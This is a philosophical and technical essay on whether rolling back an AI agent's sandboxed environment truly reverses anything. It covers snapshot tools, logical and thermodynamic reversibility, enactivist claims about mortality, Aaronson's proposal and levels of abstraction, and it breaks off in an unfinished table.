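# Is a Rolled-Back Digital Environment Really Reversible? Software State, Physical Irreversibility and Elapsed Time

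## What a rollback restores and what "reversible" can mean

A snapshot is a saved copy of chosen parts of a computer's state, such as its files, memory and running processes. A rollback resets those parts to their saved values. Both techniques are old, and people who build software agents now use them routinely. In these agents, a language model works on a task by issuing commands to a computer, reading the results and choosing the next command. An agent that repairs code may delete files or install packages, so its developers tend to confine it to a sandbox, an isolated environment that they can return to an earlier state when an attempt goes wrong. The sandbox is often a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software on a larger computer.

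A computer still draws power, gives off heat and ages during a rollback. How much of a digital environment the rollback reverses therefore depends on what one counts as part of the environment and how finely one describes it. This also matters in the philosophy of mind, because some philosophers hold that minds depend on living bodies, whose mistakes can be harmful and permanent, and an environment with an undo function seems to lack that permanence.

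The following example will recur in this report. An agent works in a virtual machine that already holds a login token, a string of characters that a website accepts as proof of identity until 10:15. At 10:00 the operator takes a snapshot. The agent then writes 1 GiB of data (about 1.07 billion bytes) to the disk, sends an email and uses the token to log in to the website. At 10:20 the operator rolls the machine back. The new data disappears from the file system, but the email stays in the recipient's inbox. The token is still there, unchanged, but the website refuses it because it expired at 10:15.

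### How snapshots and rollbacks work

The simplest way to save files is to copy the whole directory and copy it back later, which takes longer for larger directories. Faster systems use copy-on-write, which leaves the saved files unchanged and puts every later change in a separate layer. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent sandbox that works this way. To take a snapshot, the sandbox freezes the layer that currently receives changes and puts an empty one on top. To roll back, it switches the file system to the stack of layers recorded for that snapshot, without copying any old data. In the running example, the 1 GiB would stay in a layer that the file system no longer reads until a clean-up routine frees the space.

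A running process is harder to save because it consists of more than files. It has variables in memory, open connections and a position in its program. CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore In Userspace), an open-source tool for Linux, writes all this to an image on disk and can later rebuild the process from it. According to CRIU's documentation, the restoring program turns into the process it is restoring, so it has to replace its own memory with the saved memory. A small piece of code that overlaps with neither the old memory nor the new does the swap. It also restores the timers at this late stage so that they do not go off too early.

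DeltaBox keeps CRIU as a fallback and normally uses a faster method. At each snapshot, the agent's process duplicates itself, and the duplicate stays frozen in memory. At a rollback, the system kills the current process and makes a fresh duplicate of the frozen one. The duplication copies only the tables that record where memory contents are, so it takes little more than a millisecond.

Operators can also save a whole virtual machine. Firecracker, a program for running small virtual machines, saves the machine's memory and the state of its simulated hardware, and its *Snapshot support* document treats the disks as separate files. Cloud services can save the disk together with the rest. According to AWS's *Working with snapshots*, snapshots in a service built on Firecracker include process memory, the disk, network connections and open files. E2B's *Filesystem-only snapshots* describes a choice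 between a full snapshot and one that saves only the disk, which the company offers to users of its sandboxes. After a disk-only snapshot, the machine has to reboot, and whatever was running is lost.

Dong and colleagues compared the available methods by what each covers and how long it takes. The last three rows of the table give mean times they measured on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs for agents to fix. The other rows give typical ranges.

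| Method | Files | Running processes | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git worktree (version-control tool) | yes | no | 100 ms–1 s | 100 ms–1 s |
| Copying the directory | yes | no | 100 ms–10 s | 100 ms–10 s |
| Docker commit and restart | yes | no | 50 ms–10 s | 1–10 s |
| Btrfs or LVM disk snapshot | yes | no | 10–100 ms | 10 ms–1 s |
| Firecracker snapshot alone | no | yes | 200 ms–2 s | 120–700 ms |
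| CubeSandbox | yes | yes | 839.8 ms | 643.9 ms |
| E2B | yes | yes | 1,072 ms | 424.7 ms |
| DeltaBox | yes | yes | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |

Speed matters because agents that search for a solution by trial and error roll back often. The recorded runs in this test averaged 27.8 rollbacks over 30 rounds of search. A single step changed on average 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the file system, so most of each snapshot is redundant. DeltaBox is fast because it saves only the changes.

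Half the methods in the table restore files but not processes, which causes mismatches between memory and disk. If the operator restores only the disk at 10:20, a program that had loaded the new data keeps running with material in memory that no longer exists on the disk. If the operator restores only the process, its memory describes the files of 10:00 while the disk holds those of 10:20. Dong and colleagues note that two existing coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, reset their files with Git and so lose or misalign the process state. The alternative is to restart the agent and repeat every earlier action, which took 14.2 seconds per rollback in their tests. DeltaBox avoids the mismatch by taking snapshots between actions, when no file is half-written, and by holding back the restored process's next command until both files and memory are in place. The CRIU manual warns that a process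 left running after it is saved may delete files or alter connections that the saved copy needs, and a later restore may then fail.

Every method has a recovery boundary, which separates the state that a rollback restores from everything it leaves as it is. In DeltaBox, the boundary encloses the agent's process and the files of its task, but not the operating system's kernel, the program that handles network traffic or any other files in the virtual machine. CRIU's *What can change after C/R* lists some very small details that fall outside the boundary, including a process's recorded start time, its usage counters and the identifying numbers of its network sockets. Connections to the outside world may break under most of these systems; E2B drops them for clients outside the sandbox. Dong and colleagues say that handling changes on somebody else's computer requires the other side to cooperate,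 for instance by delaying an output until it is final or by carrying out a compensating action. For the email at 10:00, a compensating action would be a second email asking the recipient to ignore the first, and both emails would remain in the inbox.

### Levels of description

Whether a rollback restores a computer's memory depends on the level of description, meaning the set of variables used to describe the system. A memory chip can be described by the data it stores, by its voltages or by the positions of its particles, and a rollback may restore the data without restoring the voltages or the particle positions.

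An ordinary memory chip stores each bit in a cell with a capacitor, a component that holds electric charge. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains that the cell counts as a 1 if the voltage across the capacitor is above a threshold and as a 0 otherwise. If the threshold is 0.5 volts, cells at 0.8 and 0.9 volts both store a 1, and each of those voltages is compatible with an enormous number of electron arrangements. The rule that assigns 1 to all these arrangements is a coarse-graining, a mapping from many detailed states to one state of a higher-level description.

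Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, write such a mapping as Z = f(X), where X is the detailed state and Z the coarse one. Their example is a program that executes c = a + b. The value of c depends on a and b but not on the spin of the electrons in the transistors, and many different physical set-ups would give the same sum, which philosophers call multiple realisability. Sagawa (2013), in *Thermodynamic and Logical Reversibilities Revisited*, describes the same relation in physical terms. All the microscopic states of a memory divide into non-overlapping regions, one for each logical state, and the memory stores a given value whenever its microscopic state lies in the corresponding region.

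A rollback only has to return the machine to a physical state that represents the same software state as before. If a memory cell was at 0.9 volts at 10:00 and is at 0.8 volts after the rollback, and both voltages represent the same bit, the operator has restored the bit without restoring the voltage. The bit can also be in a different cell, because operating systems translate the addresses that programs use into physical locations and can change the translation. Let x₀ be the detailed physical state of the machine at 10:00, x₁ its physical state after the rollback, and f the function that maps each physical state to the software state it represents. The rollback works if f(x₁) = f(x₀), which can hold even when x₁ and x₀ differ in almost every physical detail.

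### Five meanings of "reversible"

Engineers, computer scientists and physicists use "reversible" for different properties, and the confusion is old. In *Bluff your way in the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, Uffink traces part of it to the English translation of Max Planck's thermodynamics textbook. Planck used the German word *umkehrbar* for a process so slow that the system stays close to equilibrium throughout, and *reversibel* for a process that can be completely undone. The translation uses "reversible" for both. If we include its use in computing, the word has at least five meanings that are relevant to the rollback.

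A system is restorable if it can be returned to an earlier state, at a stated level and within a stated boundary, by any route. This is what sandbox engineers normally mean by "reversible". The virtual machine in the example is restorable at the level of file contents and process memory, with the boundary at the edge of the virtual machine. The rollback reinstalls the old state rather than running the agent's commands backwards. If the boundary also includes the recipient's inbox, the rollback is no longer enough. The rollback also restores the token's characters but cannot restore its validity, which depends on the current time.

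Logical reversibility is a property of operations. An operation is logically reversible if one can always work out the input from the output or, in Sagawa's formal version, if no two inputs lead to the same output. Flipping a bit is logically reversible because 0 becomes 1 and 1 becomes 0, but erasing a bit is not, because 0 and 1 both become 0.

Sagawa, drawing on earlier work by the physicist Charles Bennett, shows that any operation C can be made logically reversible by keeping a copy of the input m next to the output, so that m leads to the pair (C(m), m). A stored snapshot is such a copy. So long as the boundary includes the snapshot, the agent's work between 10:00 and 10:20 is logically reversible, because the starting state can still be read. The rollback itself is not logically reversible unless the operator also saves the 10:20 state. It replaces whatever the machine held at 10:20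 with the state of 10:00, so every possible 10:20 state leads to the same result. The 1 GiB alone comprises about 8.6 billion bits, and after the rollback nobody can work out from the restored files what they were.

Whether a rollback is logically reversible also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. If a discarded layer is still on the disk, its data survives until the clean-up routine runs. Sagawa argues that even erasure could be logically reversible if every microscopic state in the universe were counted as a logical state.

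Thermodynamic reversibility concerns entropy, which in this setting measures how widely probability spreads over a system's possible microscopic states. A process is thermodynamically reversible if it produces no net entropy in the system and its surroundings together. For a system in contact with surroundings at temperature T, Sagawa gives the total entropy production as

ΔS_tot = ΔS − Q/kT,

where ΔS is the change in the system's own entropy, Q is the average heat it absorbs and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The second law of thermodynamics forbids a negative total, and a reversible process is one where the total is exactly zero. A gas of N particles that expands very slowly to twice its volume at constant temperature comes as close to this as one likes. The gas gains N ln 2 of entropy and its surroundings lose the same amount.

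Sagawa shows that thermodynamic reversibility is distinct from logical reversibility. Even the erasure of a bit, which is logically irreversible, can be thermodynamically reversible in the limit of infinite slowness, because the entropy that leaves the memory moves to the surroundings and no new entropy is created. Erasure at any finite speed creates some. Whether a process is logically reversible also depends on which physical states are counted as logical states, while thermodynamic reversibility does not. Landauer's principle sets a minimum for the heat that erasure gives off, but that minimum isn't needed to classify the running example. The machine ran for twenty minutes at ordinary speed with current flowing through resistant material, which produced net entropy, and the rollback produced a little more.

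Full recovery is what Planck meant by *reversibel*. He called a process irreversible if there is no way, "even by applying all the agencies available in Nature", to restore the complete initial state everywhere. Uffink (2006), in *Three Concepts of Irreversibility and Three Versions of the Second Law*, puts this in symbols. A process takes a system from state s_i to state s_f and its environment from Z_i to Z_f:

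⟨s_i, Z_i⟩ → ⟨s_f, Z_f⟩

Full recovery is possible if some other process leads from ⟨s_f, Z_f⟩ back to ⟨s_i, Z_i⟩. As with restorability, the route does not matter. But any equipment used must also return to its initial state, and the recovery must be achievable in the actual world, not only in a thought experiment. A slow process is not always fully recoverable. In Uffink's example, a capacitor discharges through a high resistance, which can happen arbitrarily slowly and still cannot be completely undone. The example is relevant here because the cells of a memory chip are capacitors that slowly leak.

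Planck's condition is absurdly strict if read literally, because during any experiment the Earth turns and, as Uffink remarks, an atom on Sirius emits a photon. He therefore limits "all nature" to the bodies that interacted with the system. The example fails even this weaker condition. At the level of files, s returns to its value at 10:00, but Z does not, because it includes the recipient's inbox, the website's records and the air that the computer warmed. Under Uffink's restriction, twenty minutes of the Earth's rotation no longer count against recovery. It is less clear whether the expired token counts. The website presumably checked the token against its clock when the agent logged in, so it is hard to say that the clock did not interact with the machine.

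The remaining meaning of "reversible" applies to laws of nature. A law is time-symmetric if, for every process it allows, it also allows the same process in reverse, with the directions of motion flipped. Uffink imagines a censor who bans every film that shows a violation of the law; if the law is time-symmetric, the censor reaches the same verdict whether the film runs forward or backward. Classical mechanics is time-symmetric, so it would permit a sunrise in the west, though no one will see one. A law's symmetry therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone can bring about the reversed process.

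Many physicists think the fundamental laws that govern the machine's particles are time-symmetric. Fröhlich (2022), in *Irreversibility and the Arrow of Time*, calls this a common mistake and argues that quantum mechanics has a built-in direction of time. This disagreement hardly affects the rollback question. If the laws are symmetric, they are symmetric for the virtual machine, the delivered email and an animal's body, so their symmetry cannot explain why only some things can be undone.

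### The philosophical question

The philosophers concerned with this question mostly work with 4E theories of mind, named for the words embodied, embedded, enactive and extended. Broadly, these theories hold that thinking depends on the body and its surroundings, consists in activity, and may include things outside the skin, such as a notebook. Enactive theories address life most fully. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism*, enactivists hold that minds arise from the precarious, self-sustaining activity of living creatures. "Precarious" means that a creature would cease to exist if it stopped maintaining itself. Enactivists also hold that every encounter between an organism and its environment leaves a mark on both, and that the history of these encounters shapes what the organism does next. They describe this as "laying down a path in walking". They contrast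 living things with machines that run on instructions from outside.

Someone with these views can object that an agent in a sandbox lays down no path, because its operator can always restore it to its 10:00 state. The rollback does restore the files and processes inside the virtual machine, but not the inbox or the warmed air, and the clock on the website's server reads 10:20. Anyone who calls such an environment reversible, or bases an argument about minds on its reversibility, has to specify at what level of description and within what boundary it is reversible.

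## The case that undoable environments differ from bodily life

The objection that an agent in a sandbox lays down no path begins with a claim about living things. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued that an organism exists only as long as it keeps up an activity he called metabolism. Big Think's *Why organisms are more than machines* illustrates the idea with the cell membrane, which a cell both needs in order to function and produces by functioning. If the activity stops, the organism is dead, even if all its matter is still there. A virtual machine doesn't depend on its own activity in this way. Its operator can save it on Friday, switch it off and start it again on Monday.

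### Precariousness and history

*Laying down a forking path* (Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer, 2022) defines precariousness more exactly. In a living system, every process depends on at least one other process in the system and supports at least one other, so the processes form a closed network. The network is precarious because its processes would run down without one another. An organism therefore has to keep producing the processes that produce it, whereas a crystal forms once and then keeps its shape.

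An organism can be precarious without ageing. Froese (2017), in *La vida es preciosa por ser precaria* ("Life is precious because it is precarious"), points out that some single-celled organisms don't age and can live for as long as conditions stay favourable. They are still mortal in the relevant sense, because they live by actively avoiding disintegration.

On Froese's account, Jonas thought that an organism has to treat its existence as a task because it can always cease to exist, and that this is how anything came to matter to anyone. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, infer from this that an organism's dealings with its surroundings go well or badly depending on whether they help it survive, so its standards come from its own make-up. In reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error, the software can judge how well it is doing,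 but the designer decides what counts as doing well. Rafiee and Sutton leave open what self-maintenance would mean for an artificial agent (they mention battery charge, intact hardware and learned competence) and whether a software agent with tools has a body in the relevant sense.

Enactivists also hold that living things are historical. Di Paolo and colleagues use "historical" for changes in what a system can do, as opposed to changes in its current state. Someone who learns pottery comes to notice differences between clays that used to mean nothing to her, and these differences then guide what she does. Thompson describes the living body as carrying its past in its habits of perceiving, feeling and acting. Di Paolo and colleagues are criticising the free energy principle, a mathematical theory of life and mind associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. The versions they criticise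 assume that a living system settles into a steady state, in which the probability of finding it in any given condition no longer changes. The past eventually stops affecting a system like that. Di Paolo and colleagues argue that this isn't true of organisms, because organisms keep changing the conditions under which they operate.

They do not discuss snapshots or rollbacks, so the application to sandboxes is reconstructed from their wider claims. Restoring a 10:00 snapshot at 10:20 removes whatever the agent installed or wrote down in between, along with any abilities it gained by doing so. If the operator restores the same snapshot every day for a year, the agent ends the year with the abilities it had on the first morning. A person can also lose a skill, but forgetting is a further change in a body that has lived through the year. It does not return her to the condition she was in before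 she learned the skill.

One explanation for this difference is that operators can save a computer's software separately from its hardware. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) argues that engineers design computers to keep the two as separate as possible, while organisms integrate their physical and code-like aspects as closely as possible. The neuroscientist Anil Seth similarly doubts that one can separate what a brain does from what it is. If these views are right, a body has no equivalent of the files that an operator could copy at 10:00 and restore at 10:20.

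### What critics say about resets

Among enactivists, Froese comes closest to discussing rollback directly. He compares the death of an organism with the end of a virtual agent, which exists only in a computer simulation. He argues that a virtual agent is nothing more than its formal organisation, which any number of machines can run. If somebody deletes the agent and later runs it again, the new run is computationally indistinguishable from the old one, so the agent can return from its own disintegration exactly as it was. An organism can't, because it is a particular material thing and no description of its organisation captures everything about it. Froese concludes that something that can disintegrate is precarious only if its disintegration is irrevocable. He cites Di Paolo's remark that death is the end of all function, and so differs from a function that one could reverse.

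Froese is arguing against the computer scientist Carlos Gershenson, who thinks that an organism would still have died even if somebody could rebuild it, because that particular instance would be lost. Froese accepts this for organisms but not for virtual agents, which he thinks have no particular instance to lose. That claim is contentious for a program running on a real machine, but Froese directs his criticism at theories that treat computation as purely formal. He leaves open whether it also applies to theories that define computation by the physical mechanisms that carry it out.

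One can also doubt that harm must be irrevocable to matter. A patient who will receive a drug that erases all memory of a painful procedure still has reason to fear the pain. An enactivist can reply that the patient is mortal and that pain is part of staying alive, so even her temporary pains depend on a permanent risk of death. This reply makes the claim harder to test, because every being we know to feel pain is mortal.

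Liu (2026), in *Time Without Death*, states the argument from rollback most explicitly, though Liu draws more on Martin Heidegger, Bernard Williams and other philosophers of mortality than on the enactivists. For decades, researchers have built artificial agents that die. Liu argues that in all of these systems the experimenter decides who dies and can switch death off, restore the agent from a saved copy or run the copy elsewhere. Liu's test for real finitude is "resettability", meaning whether anyone outside can exempt the agent from its fate. Humans have no such exemption. Liu adds that an agent whose actions are reversible cannot make a binding commitment, because a rollback reopens the option that the commitment closed off.

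Liu tested the last claim with simple learning programs that played a trust game, in which one player gains from investing only if the other keeps a commitment. When moves were final, investment was about 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1 and players almost always honoured their commitments. When players could roll back their moves, investment fell to about 0.05.

In another experiment, programs watched others die and then chose whether to make a sacrifice to provide for a successor. They learned what happens at death equally well whether or not they could be copied, but those that faced permanent loss made the sacrifice at a rate of about 0.95, compared with about 0.05 for those that did not.

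These effects are large, but they do not show that resettability in Liu's sense caused them. All the players were programs that Liu could stop, copy and run again, so all were resettable from outside. The conditions differed only in the rules inside the simulation. The trust game is good evidence that commitment breaks down when a participant can undo its own moves. In the running example, however, only the operator can use the undo function. The experiment does not rule out that an agent unable to roll itself back could learn to keep its promises.

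Liu also compared populations in which a dying agent's skill passed to a copy with populations in which the skill was lost unless the agent had recorded it in a shared store. Newcomers given only the shared store scored about 0.93 in the populations with loss and about 0.50, or chance, in those with copying, although individual agents were about equally skilled in both. This result partly follows from the set-up, because agents in the copying condition recorded nothing. When Liu made recording a trait that could evolve but carried a penalty, it mostly failed to evolve under permanent loss. Liu concedes that no behavioural experiment can settle whether finitude is part of what humans are, or whether we merely happen to have nobody who can exempt us from it.

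*The Metaphysics We Train* (2026), another work indebted to Heidegger, applies the thought to reinforcement learning. A system trained in this way tries to maximise a sum of future rewards such as

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The paper argues that γ is there to keep the infinite sum finite and does not represent mortality. The end of an episode is just a signal followed by a reset, so the system has "infinite lives" and calculates without stakes. The formula itself does not decide the matter. An agent that survives each step with probability γ, and gives all rewards equal weight while it lives, has exactly the same expected total. Whether the agent has anything at stake therefore depends on something outside the equation.

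*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) instead treats irreversibility as a matter of degree. A change is more irreversible the more time and energy it takes to undo, and death is the limiting case, where no reasonable amount of either would be enough. On this scale, writing the 1 GiB file is almost perfectly reversible inside the sandbox, since a fast system can roll back in a few milliseconds, while a broken bone is much less reversible. Critics can therefore point to a real difference without claiming that everything in a body is permanent. But the scale also implies that a sandbox that took a year and a power station to restore would be closer to a body than one that took two milliseconds, and it is not obvious why the time and energy needed for a reset should affect what matters to the agent.

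Designers can also choose to omit resets. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) describes an artificial agent with a simulated body that steadily declines. The agent and its environment reset after an ordinary episode, but no external reset restores the agent after it dies. The paper tests a single configuration in one scripted environment, with a body that varies along only one dimension, and does not claim to show what sense-making requires in general. The design does show that an artificial agent need not have an undo function. But if somebody could still copy the agent's files, its mortality would depend on people following the rule against restoring it, and Liu would count it as resettable.

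### Undo in software and in physical things

People also know the difference between software and physical objects from everyday use. Rossmy, Terzimehić and colleagues (2023) note in *Point of no Undo* that interface designers have considered undo essential for more than thirty years. It is one of computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's rules for good interfaces, and usability expert Jakob Nielsen asks designers to give users a clearly marked "emergency exit" from their mistakes. Undo reduces anxiety and encourages people to try unfamiliar options. Physical objects rarely offer it, as a child learns by breaking a glass.

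According to Rossmy and colleagues, undo has no visible consequences as long as the action and its effects stay inside the system and do not affect other people. They also repeat a distinction between backward recovery, in which users reverse the effects of what they did, and forward recovery, in which users find a new way from where they are to where they want to be. In the running example, the operator can use backward recovery for the disk but only forward recovery for the email.

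Designers can make a normally reversible action irreversible. The Obscura 1C is a digital camera inside a solid block of concrete. Taking out a memory card is normally easy to reverse, but here the owner has to destroy the camera to get at the photographs. Rossmy and colleagues used this and other examples to ask how finality affects the people who use a device. They found finality useful for encouraging reflection and more deliberate action. Their work supports the claim that undo changes what an action means to a human user, who remembers taking it, but it provides little evidence about a software agent whose memory the rollback also removes.

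### Aaronson's proposal

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, approaches backups from physics in his 2014 talk *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* He suggests that to be conscious, a system must perform the right computations and also "participate fully in the Arrow of Time", the difference between past and future seen in irreversible processes. His proposal does not rely on 4E theories or on anything special about biology.

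He means that the system constantly and irreversibly amplifies microscopic fluctuations into stable, large-scale records. This happens through decoherence, in which a quantum system's interactions with its surroundings spread information about its state so widely that its different possible states stop interfering with one another. Aaronson suggests that consciousness is impossible without decoherence. He does not think decoherence is enough for consciousness, since it happens all the time in stars and asteroids, and he does not think the brain is a quantum computer.

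An outsider may be unable to copy a system whose behaviour depends on amplified microscopic details. The no-cloning theorem rules out any procedure that duplicates an arbitrary unknown quantum state, and measuring the details could destroy the original. The outsider may also be unable to predict the system, even probabilistically.

An obvious difficulty is that a Geiger counter amplifies microscopic events too, and nobody thinks that it is conscious. Aaronson answers with the idea of a clean digital abstraction layer. This is a large-scale description of a system that meets three conditions:

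- an outside observer can obtain it, at least in principle, without destroying the system;
- given knowledge of the environment, the observer can use it to predict the system's behaviour very accurately;
- any quantum uncertainty appears in it only as random noise with well-understood statistics.

A Geiger counter has such a layer. Two counters next to the same source will click at different moments, but their clicks follow the same known statistics, so the counters are interchangeable. A computer also has one, even if it contains a quantum random-number generator, because we can treat the random numbers as outside input and predict what the program will do with them from the contents of its files and memory. Aaronson considers it an open question whether an animal brain has one. He thinks educated opinion might come to agree that it does if tiny robots could one day scan brains without damaging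 them and the resulting copies predicted the originals extremely well.

The argument depends on the abstraction layer, because an ordinary computer is full of irreversible physical processes. Its components constantly give off heat and decohere. But these processes affect the computation only as noise, so the computer does not take part in the arrow of time in Aaronson's sense.

Aaronson's proposal seems to permit terrible things, since a machine could plead eloquently for its life and still not be conscious. He responds by asking what it would mean to kill such a machine. If it is running a classical computation, one can in principle always restore it from a backup, or even rewind it and "uncompute" whatever tortures one had inflicted. He says there are "moral acts with irreversible consequences" only for irreversible systems.

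Uncomputing runs the steps in reverse, which restoring from a backup does not. This difference affects how much Aaronson's argument can show. During the talk, some audience members discussed whether destroying every record of an atrocity would mean that it had never happened. Aaronson accepted this only if "every record" was taken in an extreme sense. Burning books and silencing witnesses would not be nearly enough, because the air, the soil and the light leaving the Earth would still carry traces. One would have to run the region's whole physical history backwards. Restoring a virtual machine leaves the agent with no sign in its memory of what happened to it between 10:00 and 10:20, but by this standard it does not undo those events.

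The backup argument is therefore stronger about death than about suffering. If an operator deletes an agent and restores it a minute later, it is hard to say what the agent has lost beyond what happened after the snapshot. But if the operator torments the agent for twenty minutes before restoring it, those twenty minutes still happened. Whether they harmed anyone depends on whether the agent was conscious during them, and being able to restore the agent later does not settle that without Aaronson's further claim that such systems are not conscious.

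Aaronson presents all this as speculation. He introduces the talk as "for entertainment purposes only" and says he has no argument from first principles that he finds convincing. The idea attracts him because one speculative assumption would resolve many puzzles. One puzzle is whether a person should agree to die painlessly after somebody emails a complete description of her brain to Mars, where a machine builds a copy. On Aaronson's proposal she should refuse, because the copy's microscopic state has no direct causal link to hers.

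The main objection Aaronson discusses is that decoherence may never be irreversible in principle. If nothing could escape a boundary around the solar system, then according to quantum mechanics everything inside would evolve in a way that someone could in theory reverse, and after an immense time the separated possibilities would come back together. Every seemingly permanent amplification would be temporary. Aaronson's condition would then imply that nobody inside was ever conscious.

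Aaronson replies that we do not seem to live in such a box. The expansion of our universe appears to be accelerating, which creates a horizon beyond which light can never return to us. The records of what we do are heading for that horizon at the speed of light, so nothing can overtake them and bring them back. If cosmologists discovered that the universe was not like this, he would conclude that his proposal had failed, not that people had never been conscious. He also accepts the awkward consequence that one might have to look billions of years into something's future to be certain whether it met his condition.

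The reply gives "irreversible" a definite physical meaning, but it does not distinguish brains from computers, because a data centre also emits radiation that nobody can catch. The distinction depends entirely on the abstraction layer, and whether brains have one is still unknown. If they do, Aaronson's condition would count against human consciousness as much as against machine consciousness, and he would presumably have to abandon the condition.

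### The argument in premises

The enactivist argument, including the reconstructed step about sandboxes, is as follows. Each "irreversible" is in italics, followed where necessary by what it must mean for the premise to be plausible.

1. A living body can suffer *irreversible* loss: once its self-maintaining activity has ended for good, nobody can bring that organism back.
2. A living body has an *irreversible* history: its encounters change its structure, and nobody can return the whole structure to an earlier condition.
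3. Things matter to a being from its own point of view only if it can suffer *irreversible* loss and has an *irreversible* history.
4. Nothing that happens to an agent in a sandbox is *irreversible*: an operator can restore its files and processes from a snapshot.
5. Therefore, nothing in the sandbox matters to the agent from its own point of view.

Premises 1 and 2 are about an entire organism, including its matter. Premise 4 is about files and processes inside a recovery boundary, and it holds only if the agent exists entirely inside that boundary and the operator keeps a usable snapshot. The conclusion follows only if "irreversible" means the same thing in premises 3 and 4 as it does when applied to bodies.

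Aaronson's version would replace premise 3 with the claim that consciousness requires amplification of microscopic events that is *irreversible* in the sense that nobody could ever gather up the resulting records. It would replace premise 4 with the claim that a computer's clean digital abstraction layer leaves such events no role except as noise. This version is compatible with irreversible changes in the computer's hardware, but it requires that brains lack such an abstraction layer.

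## Two replies: nothing physical is reversed, and the comparison shifts levels

The argument about sandboxed agents relies on the claim that nothing that happens to such an agent is irreversible. Critics can object to this claim in two ways, which are easily confused. According to the physical-process reply, the claim is false because a computer, like a body, is a physical object that ages, gives off heat and leaves records. According to the level-shift charge, the claim may be true of the machine's software, but the argument describes the body by its matter and so compares unlike things.

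### The physical-process reply

The usual starting point is the work of Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM. In *Information Is Physical* (1991), he points out that every computation uses physical parts that obey the laws of physics, and elsewhere he writes that information is "inevitably tied to a physical representation". A file on a disk is a pattern in some material, so nobody can change the file without changing the material. Landauer adds that ordinary computers discard information at almost every step, which pushes entropy out of the memory, normally as heat.

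In the running example, the rollback took more time and electricity, and no physical process ran backwards. It left a slightly older machine with the same files as before, much as repainting a wall in its original colour leaves an extra coat of paint. On this view, the agent's environment is as irreversible as an animal's, and the operator's undo function only makes it look reversible.

Several philosophers have made the same kind of reply about life and consciousness, though not about rollbacks. Eric Schwitzgebel suggests in *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* that an ordinary desktop computer may already have a minimal form of autopoiesis, roughly the process by which a system regenerates its own components. The computer draws power from its surroundings to maintain the low-entropy state it needs to keep working. Schwitzgebel also complains in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate"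 for Consciousness?* (2026) that it is often unclear which property animals have and computers lack, or why that property should matter.

In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Johannes Kleiner makes a similar point against Anil Seth, who thinks that only living things are conscious. Kleiner argues that many of the properties Seth discusses are unique to living things only for now, and that engineers could build them into machines. Defenders of a theory that ties consciousness to one of these properties must then either accept that suitably built machines are conscious or keep switching to properties that machines don't yet have. Irreversible physical change is an especially weak way to distinguish living things from machines, because every existing computer already undergoes it.

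This reply is right about actual hardware, but it would be wrong to extend it to all computing. Landauer himself argues that no step of a computation has to dissipate some minimum amount of energy. An engineer could in principle build a computer in which every step is logically reversible. After finishing, it could copy its answer and then run all its steps backwards to its starting state, giving off as little heat as one likes if it ran slowly enough. Nobody runs agent sandboxes on machines like this.

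The critic can accept all this and still ask what it has to do with the agent. A rock also warms up and wears away, and nobody thinks anything matters to the rock. Enactivists care about precariousness, not irreversible change as such, and the agent loses nothing when the computer gives off heat or its parts wear. The operator could copy the agent's files to a new computer, scrap the old one and keep running the agent.

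This answer works only if the agent is the software, not the machine running it. It also makes the critic's argument rely less on irreversibility. Leonard Dung, whose reply to Seth is described in *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, says that arguments like Seth's need the premises that only living systems can have some feature and that consciousness requires it. The critic has now replaced plain irreversibility with the irreversible loss of a self-maintaining activity. That feature may well be unique to living things, but the critic still has to show that consciousness requires it. Matthias Michel, another commentator on Seth, notes that our bodies digest food and fight infections without our being conscious of it, so a process isn't linked to consciousness merely because it helps keep a body alive.

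### Floridi's method of levels of abstraction

The charge that the comparison shifts levels starts from Floridi's argument, in *The Method of Levels of Abstraction*, that one must say which features of a system one is observing before making claims about it.

A typed variable is a name and the set of values it can take. An observable is a typed variable and a statement of what it stands for. In Floridi's example, Peter in Oxford uses *h* for a person's height in feet, while Ann in Rome uses *h* for height in metres. They have the same typed variable but different observables, so they record different numbers for the same person. A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. The system's behaviour at that level is a condition that specifies which combinations of values can occur. For instance, the four traffic lights at a junction are never all green if they work properly.

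Another of Floridi's examples shows how much the choice can matter. An observer watches a game of chess but can see only which column each piece is in, not which row. A rook that moves up its column seems to stay where it is, and captures seem to happen by chance. Adding the rows restores ordinary chess. The observer who sees only columns could truthfully report that the pieces are back where they were ten moves ago, although on the full board they aren't.

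Floridi thinks that some questions, such as whether a terraced house is comparable to a Tuscan villa, have no sensible answer until somebody specifies a level of abstraction. He blames many philosophical muddles on people who shift levels without noticing. He draws the same lesson from the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a human from a machine by their written answers alone. The test compares two very different things using the same observables for both.

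By this standard, "the sandbox is reversible" is incomplete in the way that "*h* is 2" is incomplete, because neither statement names its observables.

Floridi says that the method still lets us rank levels by how well they fit together, how fully they use the data, and how well they explain and predict. A critic of sandboxes can therefore agree to name a level and still argue that some levels are better for finding out what matters to a being.

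### List's levels and a state that returns

Christian List's *Levels* (2019) deals directly with change over time. In his account, a coarse-graining *f*, like the mapping from a machine's physical states to its software states, assigns exactly one higher-level state to each lower-level state. A history is a sequence of states over time. If *h*(*t*) is the lower-level state at time *t*, the higher-level state at that time is *f*(*h*(*t*)).

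A system can return to an earlier state at one level but not at another. Take a memory cell that holds one bit, *b*, and let *w* be the number of times the machine has tried to write to the cell. The lower-level state is the pair (*b*, *w*). Every write flips the bit and raises the count by one, and nothing lowers the count. The higher-level description keeps only the bit, so *f*(*b*, *w*) = *b*.

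| Number of writes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
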